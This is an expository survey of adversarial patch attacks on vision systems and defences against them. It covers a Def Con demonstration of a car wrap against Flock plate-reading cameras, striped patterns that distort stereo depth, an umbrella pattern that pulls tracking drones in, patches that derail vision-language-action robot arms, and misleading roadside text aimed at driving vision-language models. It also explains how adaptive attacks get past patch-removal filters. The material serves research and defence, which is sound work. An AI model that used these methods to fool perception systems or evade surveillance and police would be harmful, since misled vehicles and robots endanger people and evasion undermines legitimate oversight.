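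Evidence from network traffic applies poorly to cameras, because traffic features depend on one another and an attacker cannot set them freely. Attackers can also do damage without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one who makes random changes and keeps the most successful. Spammers have turned whole advertisements into images to get them past filters. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that members of the public had used to fool a phone app that recognises hot dogs, including one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

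Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They concluded that all the main kinds of attack are relevant in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has too much access. In studying black-box attacks, for instance, researchers assume more queries than real systems tend to allow. The paper's economic rule is that an attack happens only if its benefit exceeds its cost, and that a defence is worth having only if it costs less than the damage it is expected to prevent.

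Grosse and colleagues also cite earlier reports of real-world evasion attacks, but "evasion" covers misspelt spam emails as well as printed patches. A lack of known patch crimes would be weak evidence that none had occurred. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that little research covers the weaknesses of deployed systems, and a successful patch could easily pass for an ordinary mistake by the model.

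### The Flock demonstration

Opponents of surveillance have most openly tried adversarial patterns on a product in service. Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that read number plates and also log a car's make, model, colour and visible damage. On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen tested one of these cameras on a 2009 Toyota Yaris that he and the motoring channel Donut Media had wrapped in a pattern from his project noRecognition. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026), the camera did not classify the Yaris as a car but did record it, so anyone watching the footage would still have seen a car.

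The public test involved one car and one camera. Swearingen also says that his patterns have defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried, TechSpot reports. No single pattern has defeated all 11. According to Assodigitale, the project simulated the printing and photographing in these tests and had full access to the models' weights. Against one target, a detector extracted from an installed camera, the best result was 148 misses in 240 cases (61.7%).

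The extracted detector matters for the threat model because researchers often assume that outsiders cannot get white-box access to a product. The 61.7% success rate is less useful to a driver who wants to avoid being tracked across a city. If each camera were an independent trial at that rate, the driver would get past five cameras unnoticed only 9% of the time.

Swearingen is keeping his strongest patterns private so that camera companies cannot quickly train against them. He has not published the camera's alert logs, and Centrum.cz noted that the demonstration had no independent audit and, at that stage, no complete video.

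Donut Media's video, as described in Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), made the result look weaker. The camera identified the unwrapped car as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. Swearingen's team says the camera saves a photograph only at 75% or more, so the pattern had to lower the confidence below that. The camera still detected the car when its whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows as well.

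Covering a car's side windows so that the driver can't see out is not a practical way to escape surveillance. In the Czech Republic, for example, the front side windows must let through 70% of the light, according to Centrum.cz. Carscoops doesn't mention a test with plain vinyl over the body and windows, so it is unclear how much the pattern contributed beyond hiding the features a detector uses to recognise a car.

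TechSpot, Carscoops and Assodigitale report no reply from Flock to the demonstration, but the company responded to the wider protest against its cameras. Anderson reports that in the same month it shortened its recommended retention period for data and began cutting off officers who appear to misuse the system. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, said people with concerns should take them to their city council.

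### Protecting privacy or evading the police

Swearingen presents noRecognition as a way to opt out of tracking, and says he felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might record who was there. His fear has some basis, since Anderson reports that police officers have used Flock data to stalk former partners and that one Texas sheriff's office used it to track a woman who may have had an abortion.

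Errors are also part of the case, although critics sometimes overstate them. Anderson cites a 2024 analysis by a Californian police department, which found that 71% of the alerts Flock sent it were due to misread plates. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* says that the cameras in Roseville, California, read only 29% of plates correctly. The two figures add up to 100%, which suggests that they come from the same analysis. If so, Jalopnik's conclusion does not follow, because misreads are bound to be more common among alerts than among all plates read. A misread is often the reason an innocent car matches a wanted one.

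Police chiefs reply that the cameras help them find stolen cars and missing people. Ledonne reports in *Kansas Citians call to action against Flock cameras* that officers in Missouri arrested a man suspected of a shooting after a Flock camera picked out his vehicle. A pattern that hid a protester's car would hide this man's equally well, and Centrum.cz notes that the project has no firm safeguard against this. The conflict is largely theoretical for now. Software might miss the wrapped Yaris, but any witness would remember it, so it would be a poor choice for someone fleeing the police.

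Most opponents of the cameras use simpler methods, much as Gilmer and colleagues would predict. Anderson counts vandalism in at least 36 states, where people have sawn cameras down, painted them and shot at them. One man in Minnesota lawfully uses a roof rake to hold a sign in front of a camera. BINJ's *Straying From The Flock* reports that city workers in Dayton, Ohio, put rubbish bags over the city's own cameras. Decisions by cities have achieved more than any pattern has. At least 100 have switched the cameras off or cancelled contracts, by the count of the campaign group DeFlock.

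Simple methods carry legal risks and don't always work. Langley points out that vandals are committing a felony, and any assessment of an attack should include the penalty. Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* describes a driver in New York who paid $56 for two anti-camera plate stickers and got a ticket anyway. Even when the camera can't read a plate, the rest of the car is still visible. Gilmer and colleagues were too confident about sprays and covers, so there is still a reason to use subtler attacks. The journalist Benn Jordan has shown a clear sticker that leaves a plate legible to people but confuses the software, and The Blaze describes a project for patterned plate frames with a similar aim.

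There is also a market for wearable patterns. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) notes that many companies make such clothing. According to Centrum.cz, noRecognition's crowdfunding campaign raised over $40,000 against a goal of $5,000. Sales show that people want the protection, but they are not evidence that the clothes provide it.

### Graffiti, dirt and other accidents

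If robustness to patches also helped with dirty or partly hidden signs, a defence could be worth deploying even on roads where nobody attacks the signs. The simplest reason to expect this is that a proof covering every possible pattern within a region also covers a leaf, a splash of mud or graffiti that fits inside it. On the same test images, accuracy with such a blemish cannot fall below the certified accuracy.

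That floor may be too low to be useful. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 68.2% for a square covering 1% of the image. An undefended classifier may well do better on ordinary dirt, because nobody has designed the dirt to cause an error. The proof also covers only one small square, so it would not apply to mud spread across a whole sign or to several patches of graffiti.

Direct measurements are scarce. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that its designers had trained to withstand faint changes. They drew a single line across each image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to find a line that caused an error, without using any knowledge of the model. The images were very simple and the defence was different from training on patches, so the result is weak evidence of how a patch-trained model would cope with graffiti.

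In Woo and Lee's on-screen tests, a random pattern on a car's roof lowered the detector's average precision about 72% as much as an optimised pattern did. A random pattern is only a rough stand-in for dirt or cargo, but a defence that prevented this part of the loss would also help when there is no attack.

Gu and colleagues' results for vision transformers show, however, that a model can resist ordinary covering and still be vulnerable to patches. An engineer who wants resistance to both has to test with photographs of real dirt and graffiti as well as optimised patches. These tests would also show whether a defence justifies a small loss of clean accuracy, because dirty and damaged signs are common enough to justify that loss, while attacked ones probably are not.

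## Patches against depth estimation, driving models and robots

A label is either right or wrong, but robots and vehicles also use models that output a distance, a sentence or a movement. The effect of an error in these outputs depends on its size and on what the machine does next. A distance error of ten centimetres can make a robot miss a cup, but it hardly matters to a car 50 metres behind a truck.

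A guarantee about labels therefore does not apply to depth estimation. Certified accuracy counts the images for which the correct label provably still scores highest when a patch is present. A depth model estimates a distance instead of choosing among labels, so a useful proof would have to limit the error in that distance, for example to half a metre.

A sequence of movements is harder still, because the model has to choose many times in a row. If a proof covers each frame with 99% probability, independently of the others, it covers all 220 frames of a task in only about 11% of runs (0.99²²⁰). Many of the other runs might still succeed, because a robot can correct small errors, but the proof wouldn't guarantee it. One wrong movement also changes what the camera sees next, so the robot may reach situations that no test image represents.

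### How stripes distort stereo depth

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software finds each point of the left picture in the right one and measures how far it has moved sideways, which is called the disparity. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows that depth is inversely proportional to disparity:

z = fB / d

Here z is the depth, f the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the two lenses and d the disparity. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels.

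Repeated patterns cause trouble because several places in the right picture match equally well. If the object has vertical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20, 30 and 40 pixels all look correct, and they correspond to depths of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres. For a flat surface facing the camera, a match that is n stripes out gives a depth of

z · B / (B + nP)

where P is the real spacing of the stripes, 10 centimetres in this example. The error is a fixed proportion of the distance. With n = 1, the object seems a quarter closer than it is, whether it is 5 metres away or 20, as long as the camera can still make out the stripes.

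However, the software can still choose the correct match. In *DepthVanish*, Xing and colleagues (2025) found that simply repeating a pattern inside a small patch had almost no effect, giving an estimated depth of 7.1 metres when the true depth was 7. They then optimised patterns broken up by intervals, which fooled two research models, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, and a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense.

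*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searched for effective kinds of pattern instead of adjusting single pixels, and found that dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp detail were the important features. In its road test, a small unmanned vehicle with cameras mounted as high as an SUV's drove to within two metres of each patch. The vehicle had no laser scanner, so the "true" depths were also estimated from images, which makes the measured errors less certain.

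In September 2026 the University of Florida announced that black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge how far away an obstacle is (University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*). Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and AI models. A small, well-placed pattern could be enough to cause the error. In a driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and the perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger a response such as braking.

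The announcement doesn't give the error in metres, the success rate or the names of the products, so it doesn't show how often a vehicle would brake, or why simple patterns worked here when plain repetition failed in *DepthVanish*. It also calls the weakness "previously overlooked", which is too strong, because *DepthVanish* had described it a year earlier and cited an older attack that spread repeated noise over the whole image.

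The Florida team's most useful point is that a striped fence can cause the same problem without an attacker, so manufacturers have a reason to fix it even if nobody ever uses a patch. The team wrote a software change for conventional algorithms that recognises repetition and prevents the wrong match, and modified the models in AI systems.

Other attacks on depth estimation are not limited to a printed patch. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that covers a whole car and blends it into the background, and reports missed obstacles and faulty path planning in a full driving software stack. Zhou, Yan and colleagues used projected light and lens flare to create false depth in two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED and the RealSense. They also made a commercial drone stop suddenly or drift away.

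Drones that follow a person have a related weakness. In an attack called FlyTrap, computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, put an optimised pattern on an umbrella. According to heise online's *FlyTrap disables autonomous targeting drones with an umbrella*, the tracking software calculates that the person holding the umbrella is moving away, so the drone flies closer until someone can catch it in a net or make it crash. The trade site DroneXL (2026) links the attack to a consumer drone, the DJI Mini 4 Pro. UC Irvine News' *UC Irvine researchers expose critical security vulnerability in autonomous drones* (2026) points to consequences for border security, policing and privacy. The attacker has an obvious motive in this case, because the drone is following the person who carries the umbrella.

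### Robots that turn pictures into movements

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the bread in the basket", and outputs a robot's next movement. A typical movement consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats. OpenVLA, a widely studied open model, picks each number from a fixed list, much as a classifier picks a label. Others, such as Pi0, generate a continuous path.

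An attack usually counts as successful if the robot fails to finish its task within a set number of steps. But robots also fail without any attack, and an unfamiliar object on the table can disrupt them, so a good test needs control runs with no patch and with a harmless patch.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenVLA in simulation with no patch, an ordinary patch and an optimised patch. The optimised patches were natural-looking images, made with an image generator to steer the robot towards a chosen action, such as standing still. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of its tasks with no patch and 60.5% with an ordinary one. With an optimised patch, it completed 14.0% when the attacker could see only the model's outputs, and none when the attacker had full access. The ordinary patch therefore reduced task completion by about a quarter as much as the outputs-only patch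 did.

An attack that uses only the model's outputs still needs a lot of access. Han and colleagues allowed 204,800 queries per patch, so in practice the attacker needs a copy of the model or an unmonitored service that runs it. In a separate test with 12,800 queries, a sixteenth as many, the attack made the robot fail in 49% of runs.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, studied an attacker who sees only the first few frames of a run and must then design one patch for the rest of it. The method chooses the patch's position using the model's attention, which shows how strongly each part of the image influences the model's processing of each word. It then optimises the pattern to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path. When the attacker saw 30 frames,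 of a possible 220 to 520, the patch left OpenVLA with a success rate of 19.0% in simulation. With 10 frames, the rate was 41.3%. The attacker still needs access to the model's internals.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, replaced the flat patch with a patterned ball with a 3-centimetre radius. They changed the pattern at random, ran the whole task twice to see which direction of change worked better, and repeated this 500 times for each combination of model and task. The method needed access only to the model's outputs, but it required a simulator for the trial runs and about a week on a powerful processor.

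| Study and attacker's access | Setting | Success without attack | Success with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues: full access | Simulation, OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0% |
| Han and colleagues: outputs only | Simulation, OpenVLA | 76.5% | 14.0% |
| Wang, Han and colleagues: internals, first frames only | Real arm, bottle into pot | 72% | 12% |
| Wang, Han and colleagues: internals, first frames only | Real arm, toy tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% |
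| Yang and colleagues: outputs only | Simulation, RDT and Pi0, tidy table | 57.1% and 75.1% | 25.7% and 36.4% |
| Yang and colleagues: outputs only | Simulation, RDT and Pi0, cluttered scene | 33.5% and 35.4% | 2.1% and 1.9% |
| Yang and colleagues: outputs only | Real two-armed robot, RDT and Pi0 | 43.2% and 60.2% | 17.6% and 28.4% |

The physical results for robot arms are stronger than those for printed stop signs on commercial cars. Wang, Han and colleagues ran each task 50 times with their 18-centimetre printed patch and 50 times without it, so chance cannot explain the difference. Yang and colleagues' ball had about 82% as much effect on the real robot as on a tidy table in simulation. But the conditions help the attacker, because a robot arm works at a fixed table close to its cameras, and in Wang, Han and colleagues' tests the patch faced the camera squarely throughout.

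Neither physical test included a harmless object for comparison. Judging by Han and colleagues' simulation, an ordinary print or a plain ball might also cause some of the loss, but probably not most of a fall from 72% to 12%.

The object's position also matters. The ball cut the robot's success rate by 31 to 40 percentage points when all three cameras could see it, but by 14 to 19 when only one could. A larger ball, with a radius of 5 centimetres, worked less well because it kept slipping out of view as the arm moved.

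All these targets were research models running on laboratory robots, and most of the models were openly available. The tests show what could happen to a product built on such a model, but no one in these studies attacked a robot in commercial service.

### After the patch has gone

Han and colleagues also demonstrated their patch on a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, carried on when they took it away, and froze again when they put it back. Although this arm resumed its task, *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the harm often continues after a patch is removed.

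The experiments ran entirely in simulation, with a version of OpenVLA that plans eight steps at a time, or 0.4 seconds of movement. The researchers pasted a patch covering 5% of the picture into both camera views and waited until it measurably changed the robot's actions. After a set time, they removed it and let the same model continue from wherever the robot now was. Every comparison run had the same number of steps left.

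A lower success rate after the patch was removed could result from anything that pushed the robot off course. Wu, Guo and colleagues therefore ran three controls: a random patch of the same size, random errors as large as those the optimised patch caused, and errors of that size always in one direction. The table gives the share of runs that still succeeded on a set of long tasks.

| Time from first effect to removal | Optimised patch | Random patch | Random errors of equal size | Equal errors in one direction |
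|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

On a second set of tasks, 39.3% of runs recovered after two seconds of the optimised patch, compared with at least 85.4% for the controls.

In general, the harm lasts because a wrong movement shifts the arm or the objects, and the model must then act from a position that was rare or absent in its training, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Wu, Guo and colleagues rule out the simple explanations for why an optimised patch does so much more harm than other errors of the same size, but say they have not identified the mechanism. The patch's errors did point in a consistent direction from one moment to the next, but the robot mostly recovered in the control with a constant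 error direction. On the long tasks, the arm also spent more time touching its surroundings, an average of 8.9 steps against 3.9 with the random patch. No object left the workspace, and the failed runs all ended because the robot ran out of steps.

The frozen arm is consistent with these results because a robot stopped by a patch stays roughly where it was and can resume. A patch that drives the robot elsewhere changes the situation it has to resume from.

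Defences that rely on detection need to act quickly. Even a perfect detector would rescue only about a third of the long tasks if it removed this patch two seconds after the patch took effect. Wu, Guo and colleagues also retrained the model to keep working with the patch in view. On the runs they selected for this test, the retrained model succeeded 47.4% of the time when they switched to it after 0.4 seconds and 20.5% when they switched after 2 seconds. More conventional training on attacked images did about as well, so the timing of the switch mattered more than the training method.

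### Driving models that answer in sentences

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and a question and replies in text. It might describe a junction, predict what a cyclist will do or recommend slowing down. Researchers testing a patch therefore have to decide which changes in the reply count as errors.

In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) used a substitute model to make faint changes to recorded driving videos, then tested the videos on three other models. They measured success by comparing the words in each model's answers before and after the attack. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 71% of videos with Video-LLaVA, 84.2% with Qwen2.5-VL and 46.2% with Dolphins, a model designed for driving.

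Word overlap is a poor measure of danger. "Slow down" and "reduce speed", which Bin Jahlan and colleagues give as equivalent, have no words in common. "The car should stop at the junction" and "The car should not stop at the junction" mean opposite things but share six of their seven different words. A high success rate on this measure shows that the attack changed the answers, but not that a car would have done anything unsafe. The attacks were also digital and targeted research models, so the figures are weak evidence of what a sticker beside the road would do.

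Bin Jahlan and colleagues cite two lines of work that come closer. An attack called CAD reduced the share of a route that the vehicle completed, which is a measure of driving rather than wording. Physical patches also transferred well between Dolphins and two other driving models, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, especially when the models shared an image-processing component based on CLIP, a network that links pictures with text. Systems from different carmakers that use the same open component could therefore share its weaknesses, even if the rest of their software differs.

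Vision-language models can also interpret written text, so an attacker can mislead them with words placed in the scene. Optimised patches are usually meaningless to people and require a model to design them on, whereas readable text can be written without gradients or queries. Someone could put up a board with a false statement about the road, and the model might treat it as information about the scene. Unlike a malicious typed instruction, this does not require access to the robot's or car's command channel. Bin Jahlan and colleagues describe work by Chung and colleagues that automatically generates misleading text for traffic scenes, and an attack called PG-Attack that combines deceptive text with optimised changes.

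Optimised patches and written signs need different defences. A model has no legitimate use for an optimised pattern, so a defence can try to remove it or limit its influence. A driving model cannot ignore all text, because it has to respond to genuine signs such as "road closed" and "diversion". A proof that no small patch can change the model's output would cover a small malicious sign, but it would also mean that a genuine sign of the same size could not change the output when it should. The system has to judge which text has authority. That depends on who put the text there, which may not be clear from the image.

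## Defences tested by experiment: training, detection and removal

Engineers can train a model to cope with optimised patterns, remove the patch before the model receives the image, or clean the whole image. Most of these defences have no proof of robustness. The evidence for them is how accurate the model remains under attack, and a stronger attack might reduce that accuracy further.

### Training on patched images

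Adversarial training with patches shows the model attacked images together with their correct labels. With w for the model's weights, J for the loss and A(x) for the images the attacker can produce, training looks for the weights that achieve

min over w of E[ J(w, x, y) + max over x′ in A(x) of J(w, x′, y) ]

Adversarial training uses a loss with two terms. The first keeps the model accurate on clean images, and the second penalises its worst error on a patched image. There are too many possible patches to find the worst one, so training uses the worst that a short search can find. The method therefore assumes that real patches will resemble the ones in training. It slows training, but the finished model runs as fast as before.

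Wu and colleagues first moved a grey rectangle across the image to find where it raised the loss most, then fixed it there and optimised the pattern inside. The table shows accuracy on digitally altered images. The stickers are from the 2017 stop-sign attack, and the face patch covers 10% of the image.

| Training | Clean signs, all kinds | Stop signs with stickers | Clean faces | Faces with patch |
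|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 25% | 99.3% | 41.2% |
| Against faint changes | 97.0% | 42.5% | 94.2% | 34.4% |
| With rectangles | 92.5% | 90.5% | 99.3% | 97.8% |

Training with a single small square also protected against several stickers spread over a sign, but the test used only 40 stop signs. Patch size mattered more than shape. The face model had been trained on rectangles covering 10% of the picture, and its accuracy fell to 24.2% when the patch covered 25%.

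Wu and colleagues found evidence that training against faint changes failed because it is the wrong preparation for a patch, not because such changes are too hard to learn from. The face model in the middle row was still right 83.8% of the time when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 4 brightness levels. It had learned to resist weak signals spread over the picture but had not been trained on a strong signal in one place. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a person detector. After training against faint changes, the detector's average precision was above 93% under two faint attacks but only 9.6% against adversarial patches on T-shirts.

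In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) let the patch move during the search, shifting it by two pixels at each step if that raised the loss. The patch covered 6.25% of the image and had to stay out of the centre so that it could not hide the object. Adversarial training raised accuracy against their strongest attack from 0% to 54.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 1.2% to 89.4% on German traffic signs. Accuracy on images without patches did not fall on either dataset. Training on patches with random patterns gave only 0.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, so the training patches need optimised patterns.

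Trying all four directions required five times as many passes through the network. When Rao and colleagues gave each method the same computation, choosing positions at random and searching longer for the pattern worked better on CIFAR-10, while optimising positions still worked better on traffic signs. They also showed that testing with a weak attack can overstate a defence's robustness. One CIFAR-10 model was right 83.6% of the time against a 10-step attack but 42.8% against a 1,000-step attack.

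*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended patch training to object detectors, combining small patches placed where the model was most sensitive with faint changes over the whole image. Against a re-optimised patch, the detector Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 37.3% without a defence, 35.4% after training on square patches alone, 56.1% after training on faint changes alone and 77.6% after the combined training. The combined training lowered average precision on clean images by 0.8 points, and reusing gradients kept training time close to normal. Faint changes are therefore useful when added to patch training, but they are unreliable alone. On another detector, FCOS, training only on faint changes lowered average precision against the patch from 53.9% to 29.9%.

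Training on one patch protects mainly against that patch. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested a patch on vision-language models that take infrared images. The patch succeeded 94.3% of the time before training and 15.3% afterwards, but a new patch optimised against the trained model succeeded 78.0% of the time. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), further rounds of training against new patches improved the detectors, but the next round of patches still did damage.

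### Finding the patch and removing it

A removal defence scores each part of the image for how much it looks like a patch, then blacks out, blurs or refills the parts that score above a threshold. The ordinary model then processes the result. The model does not need retraining, but the defence relies on patches having some recognisable feature.

Local gradients smoothing, an early example, assumes that brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels inside a patch. It computes

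x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − λ · g(x))

where g(x) measures the sharpness of the change at each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the filter. With λ = 1, a pixel with a sharpness of 0.9 keeps a tenth of its brightness, while a pixel in a smooth area hardly changes. Digital watermarking, another early filter, instead looks for dense regions of pixels that strongly affect the model's loss, and masks them.

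In a clean picture, however, the pixels that matter most usually belong to the object itself. Watermarking therefore lowers accuracy on clean images, by 12% according to *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* and by 22.8% according to *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), which introduced the rival filter.

### How an adaptive attack gets past a filter

A patch designed for the undefended classifier usually has the feature the filter detects, so the filter removes the patch. An adaptive attacker treats the filter F as part of the model and raises the loss of C(F(x′)) instead of C(x′). The optimisation then favours changes that survive the filter and still mislead the classifier C. A hard threshold inside the filter gives no useful gradient, but the attacker can run the real filter in the forward pass and treat it as if it left the image unchanged when computing the gradient.

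*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, which also introduced the first proof of robustness to patches, tested both early filters this way. With a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, accuracy under the smoothing filter was 78% when the attack ignored the filter and 14% when it took the filter into account. With watermarking, the same change in the attack reduced accuracy from 56% to 13%. The designers of the smoothing filter had claimed that it resisted attacks that approximate the gradient. The attacker could place the patch only in the corners of the image, so other placements might reduce accuracy further.

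Zhang and colleagues proposed a filter that blurs regions where brightness varies too strongly at any of several scales, with a basic threshold of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who knows this can stay under the threshold by restricting the whole pattern to a band of greys 0.17 wide. On an ordinary detector, this was more effective than optimising through the filter, with average precision at 58.8% rather than 71.7%. But the narrow band worked badly on a detector trained against faint changes, and even the best of three adaptive attacks left that detector's average precision at 88.0%.

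Zhang and colleagues argue that a pattern which escapes the filter must be a small change to the image, and that training already covers small changes. However, they prove the converse, that small changes produce weak variation. A plain grey square, for example, has no variation inside it even if it differs greatly from what it covers. The experiments still support combining the two. Against the T-shirt patches, the combination raised average precision from 9.6% to 62.0%, while the other defences they added to the same detector reached at most 42.0%.

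### Cleaning the whole image

Compression, smoothing and similar transformations can be applied without finding the patch. They rely on the harmful part of an image being faint or finely detailed, which is true of changes to every pixel but not of a patch made of large blocks of strong colour. When Rao and colleagues tested a filter that keeps only the strongest components of an image's frequencies, their attack still caused errors on 96.7% of CIFAR-10 images. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a form of JPEG compression lowered a trained detector's average precision on clean images from 96.0% to 89.9% and did not help against patches.

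Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, offer a more powerful version. DiffPure adds noise to the input and then has a diffusion model remove it, which is intended to remove the attack as well. *DIFFender* (2023) explains that this fails for patches because enough noise to erase the patch also erases the content of the picture. At a medium noise level, the diffusion model restored everything except the patch. DIFFender uses that difference to locate the patch and repaints only that region, so it is a removal defence.

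Diffusion also makes defences harder to test. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks that assume the cleaning step leaves the image unchanged work well against simple filters but poorly against diffusion, which substantially alters even clean images. The failure of such an attack is therefore weak evidence that a diffusion defence is safe. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that attackers have broken DiffPure by computing the gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps.

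### Eleven defences on the same test

Defence papers often use different patches, detectors and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, tested 11 defences, two of them provable, on person detection. It used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches and 94,000 images. The table gives average precision for the other nine defences, averaged over the detectors, against hiding attacks designed without regard to any defence.

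| Defence | How it finds the patch | Clean images | Patched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.7% | 30.7% |
| NutNet | Network that can rebuild only clean images | 89.4% | 76.5% |
| PAD | Region that does not fit its surroundings | 91.4% | 76.1% |
| NAPGuard | Detector trained on patches | 92.7% | 75.9% |
| Local gradients smoothing | Sharp changes in brightness | 86.6% | 71.6% |
| Ad-YOLO | Extra "patch" class in the detector | 92.7% | 63.1% |
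| SAC | Network trained to outline patches | 92.7% | 60.9% |
| Jedi | Unusually disordered pixels | 87.9% | 58.9% |
| Zmask | Unusually strong internal features | 91.0% | 56.7% |
| DIFFender | Region that diffusion fails to restore | 86.6% | 56.2% |

PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. It also did worse than many of the others on photographs of printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches. DIFFender may have scored low partly because its published code was incomplete and the researchers had to rebuild it. In the study's supplement, filling the removed area with black, grey or a reconstructed background made little difference overall. Slow, realistic reconstruction is therefore hard to justify when the only aim is to detect people.

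How precisely a defence located the patch was a poor predictor of whether the detector still found the person. NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. The researchers recommend measuring how well the detector finds the attacked object.

Most defences helped little against patches that looked like ordinary pictures, such as a dog. These patches were weaker attacks, leaving average precision above 70% without any defence, so a defence had less to recover. The 2025 study found that their fine detail, which earlier work had identified as the problem, hardly differed from that of other patches. It concluded that the defences had been trained on too narrow a range of examples. Retraining on the new collection raised average precision by an average of 15.09 points, though the gain varied by design. Against one kind of patch absent from the new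 training set, SAC improved from 4.2% to 71.3%, but Ad-YOLO only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

The study then tested each defence against adaptive attacks, which only five of the ten original papers it checked had discussed. It concluded that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. They easily defeated SAC but left PAD largely unaffected. Jedi and Zmask also resisted them fairly well, because suppressing the features these defences detect weakens the patch itself.

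PAD's result should be treated with caution because the researchers could not compute gradients through it. They made the patch blend in with its surroundings instead, and a better search for an attack may later succeed. The defences also ranked differently in other adaptive tests. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that SAC raised average precision against a patch from 37.3% to 57.1%, while NAPGuard reached 47.0%. Ten of the defences they tested did not involve training on faint changes, and none of these exceeded 6.0% average precision against clothing covered entirely in an adversarial pattern.

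### Where an unproved defence still helps

A filter or a retrained model can stop patches already in circulation, as it did with the known patch in the infrared test, because their designs were not adapted to the defence. An attacker without access to the defended model also has difficulty tailoring a patch to it. Two attacks designed on other models barely worked against detectors trained by Li and colleagues' method.

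For known patches, the cost on clean images can decide between defences that protect about equally well. The earlier rule, c / (c + g), gives a rough idea of how common attacks must be before each defence reduces total errors, although average precision is not the same as accuracy:

- NutNet loses 3.29 points and gains 45.79, so attackers would have to supply more than 6.7% of the images.
- NAPGuard loses 0.02 points and gains 45.20, which puts the threshold at about 0.04%.

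NAPGuard would be the better choice on almost any street, even though NutNet scores slightly higher under attack. Training on patches can also help where there are no attackers. *IPG* (2025) reports that training a detector on a varied set of patches significantly improved its performance when ordinary objects covered part of the view.

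## Defences with a proof: voting over image regions and masking

A filter or a retrained model can fail as soon as somebody designs a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within the threat model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For an image x with correct label y, the proof establishes that

D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)

where D is the whole defended system and A(x) is the set of images the attacker can produce. No patch of the permitted size can then change the label, whatever its pattern or position and however much the attacker knows about the defence.

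Each proof covers a single image. Researchers run a checking procedure on every image in a labelled test set, and certified accuracy is the share that pass. An image that fails may still be safe, because the procedures test conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Accuracy under the worst possible attack is therefore at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured under any actual attack.

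There are far too many possible patterns to try them all, so certified defences instead limit how much any patch can do.

### Interval bounds

The first certified defence against patches, in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, uses interval bounds. For a given patch position, each pixel inside the patch gets the range 0 to 1, because the attacker can set it to anything, and each pixel outside keeps its exact value. The method then works out a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, and the layer multiplies them by weights W and adds constants b, the outputs lie within

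Wc + b ± |W|r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The non-linear function that follows never decreases, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. The label is safe from a patch in that position if the correct class is certain to score higher than every other class. Repeating the calculation for every position completes the proof.

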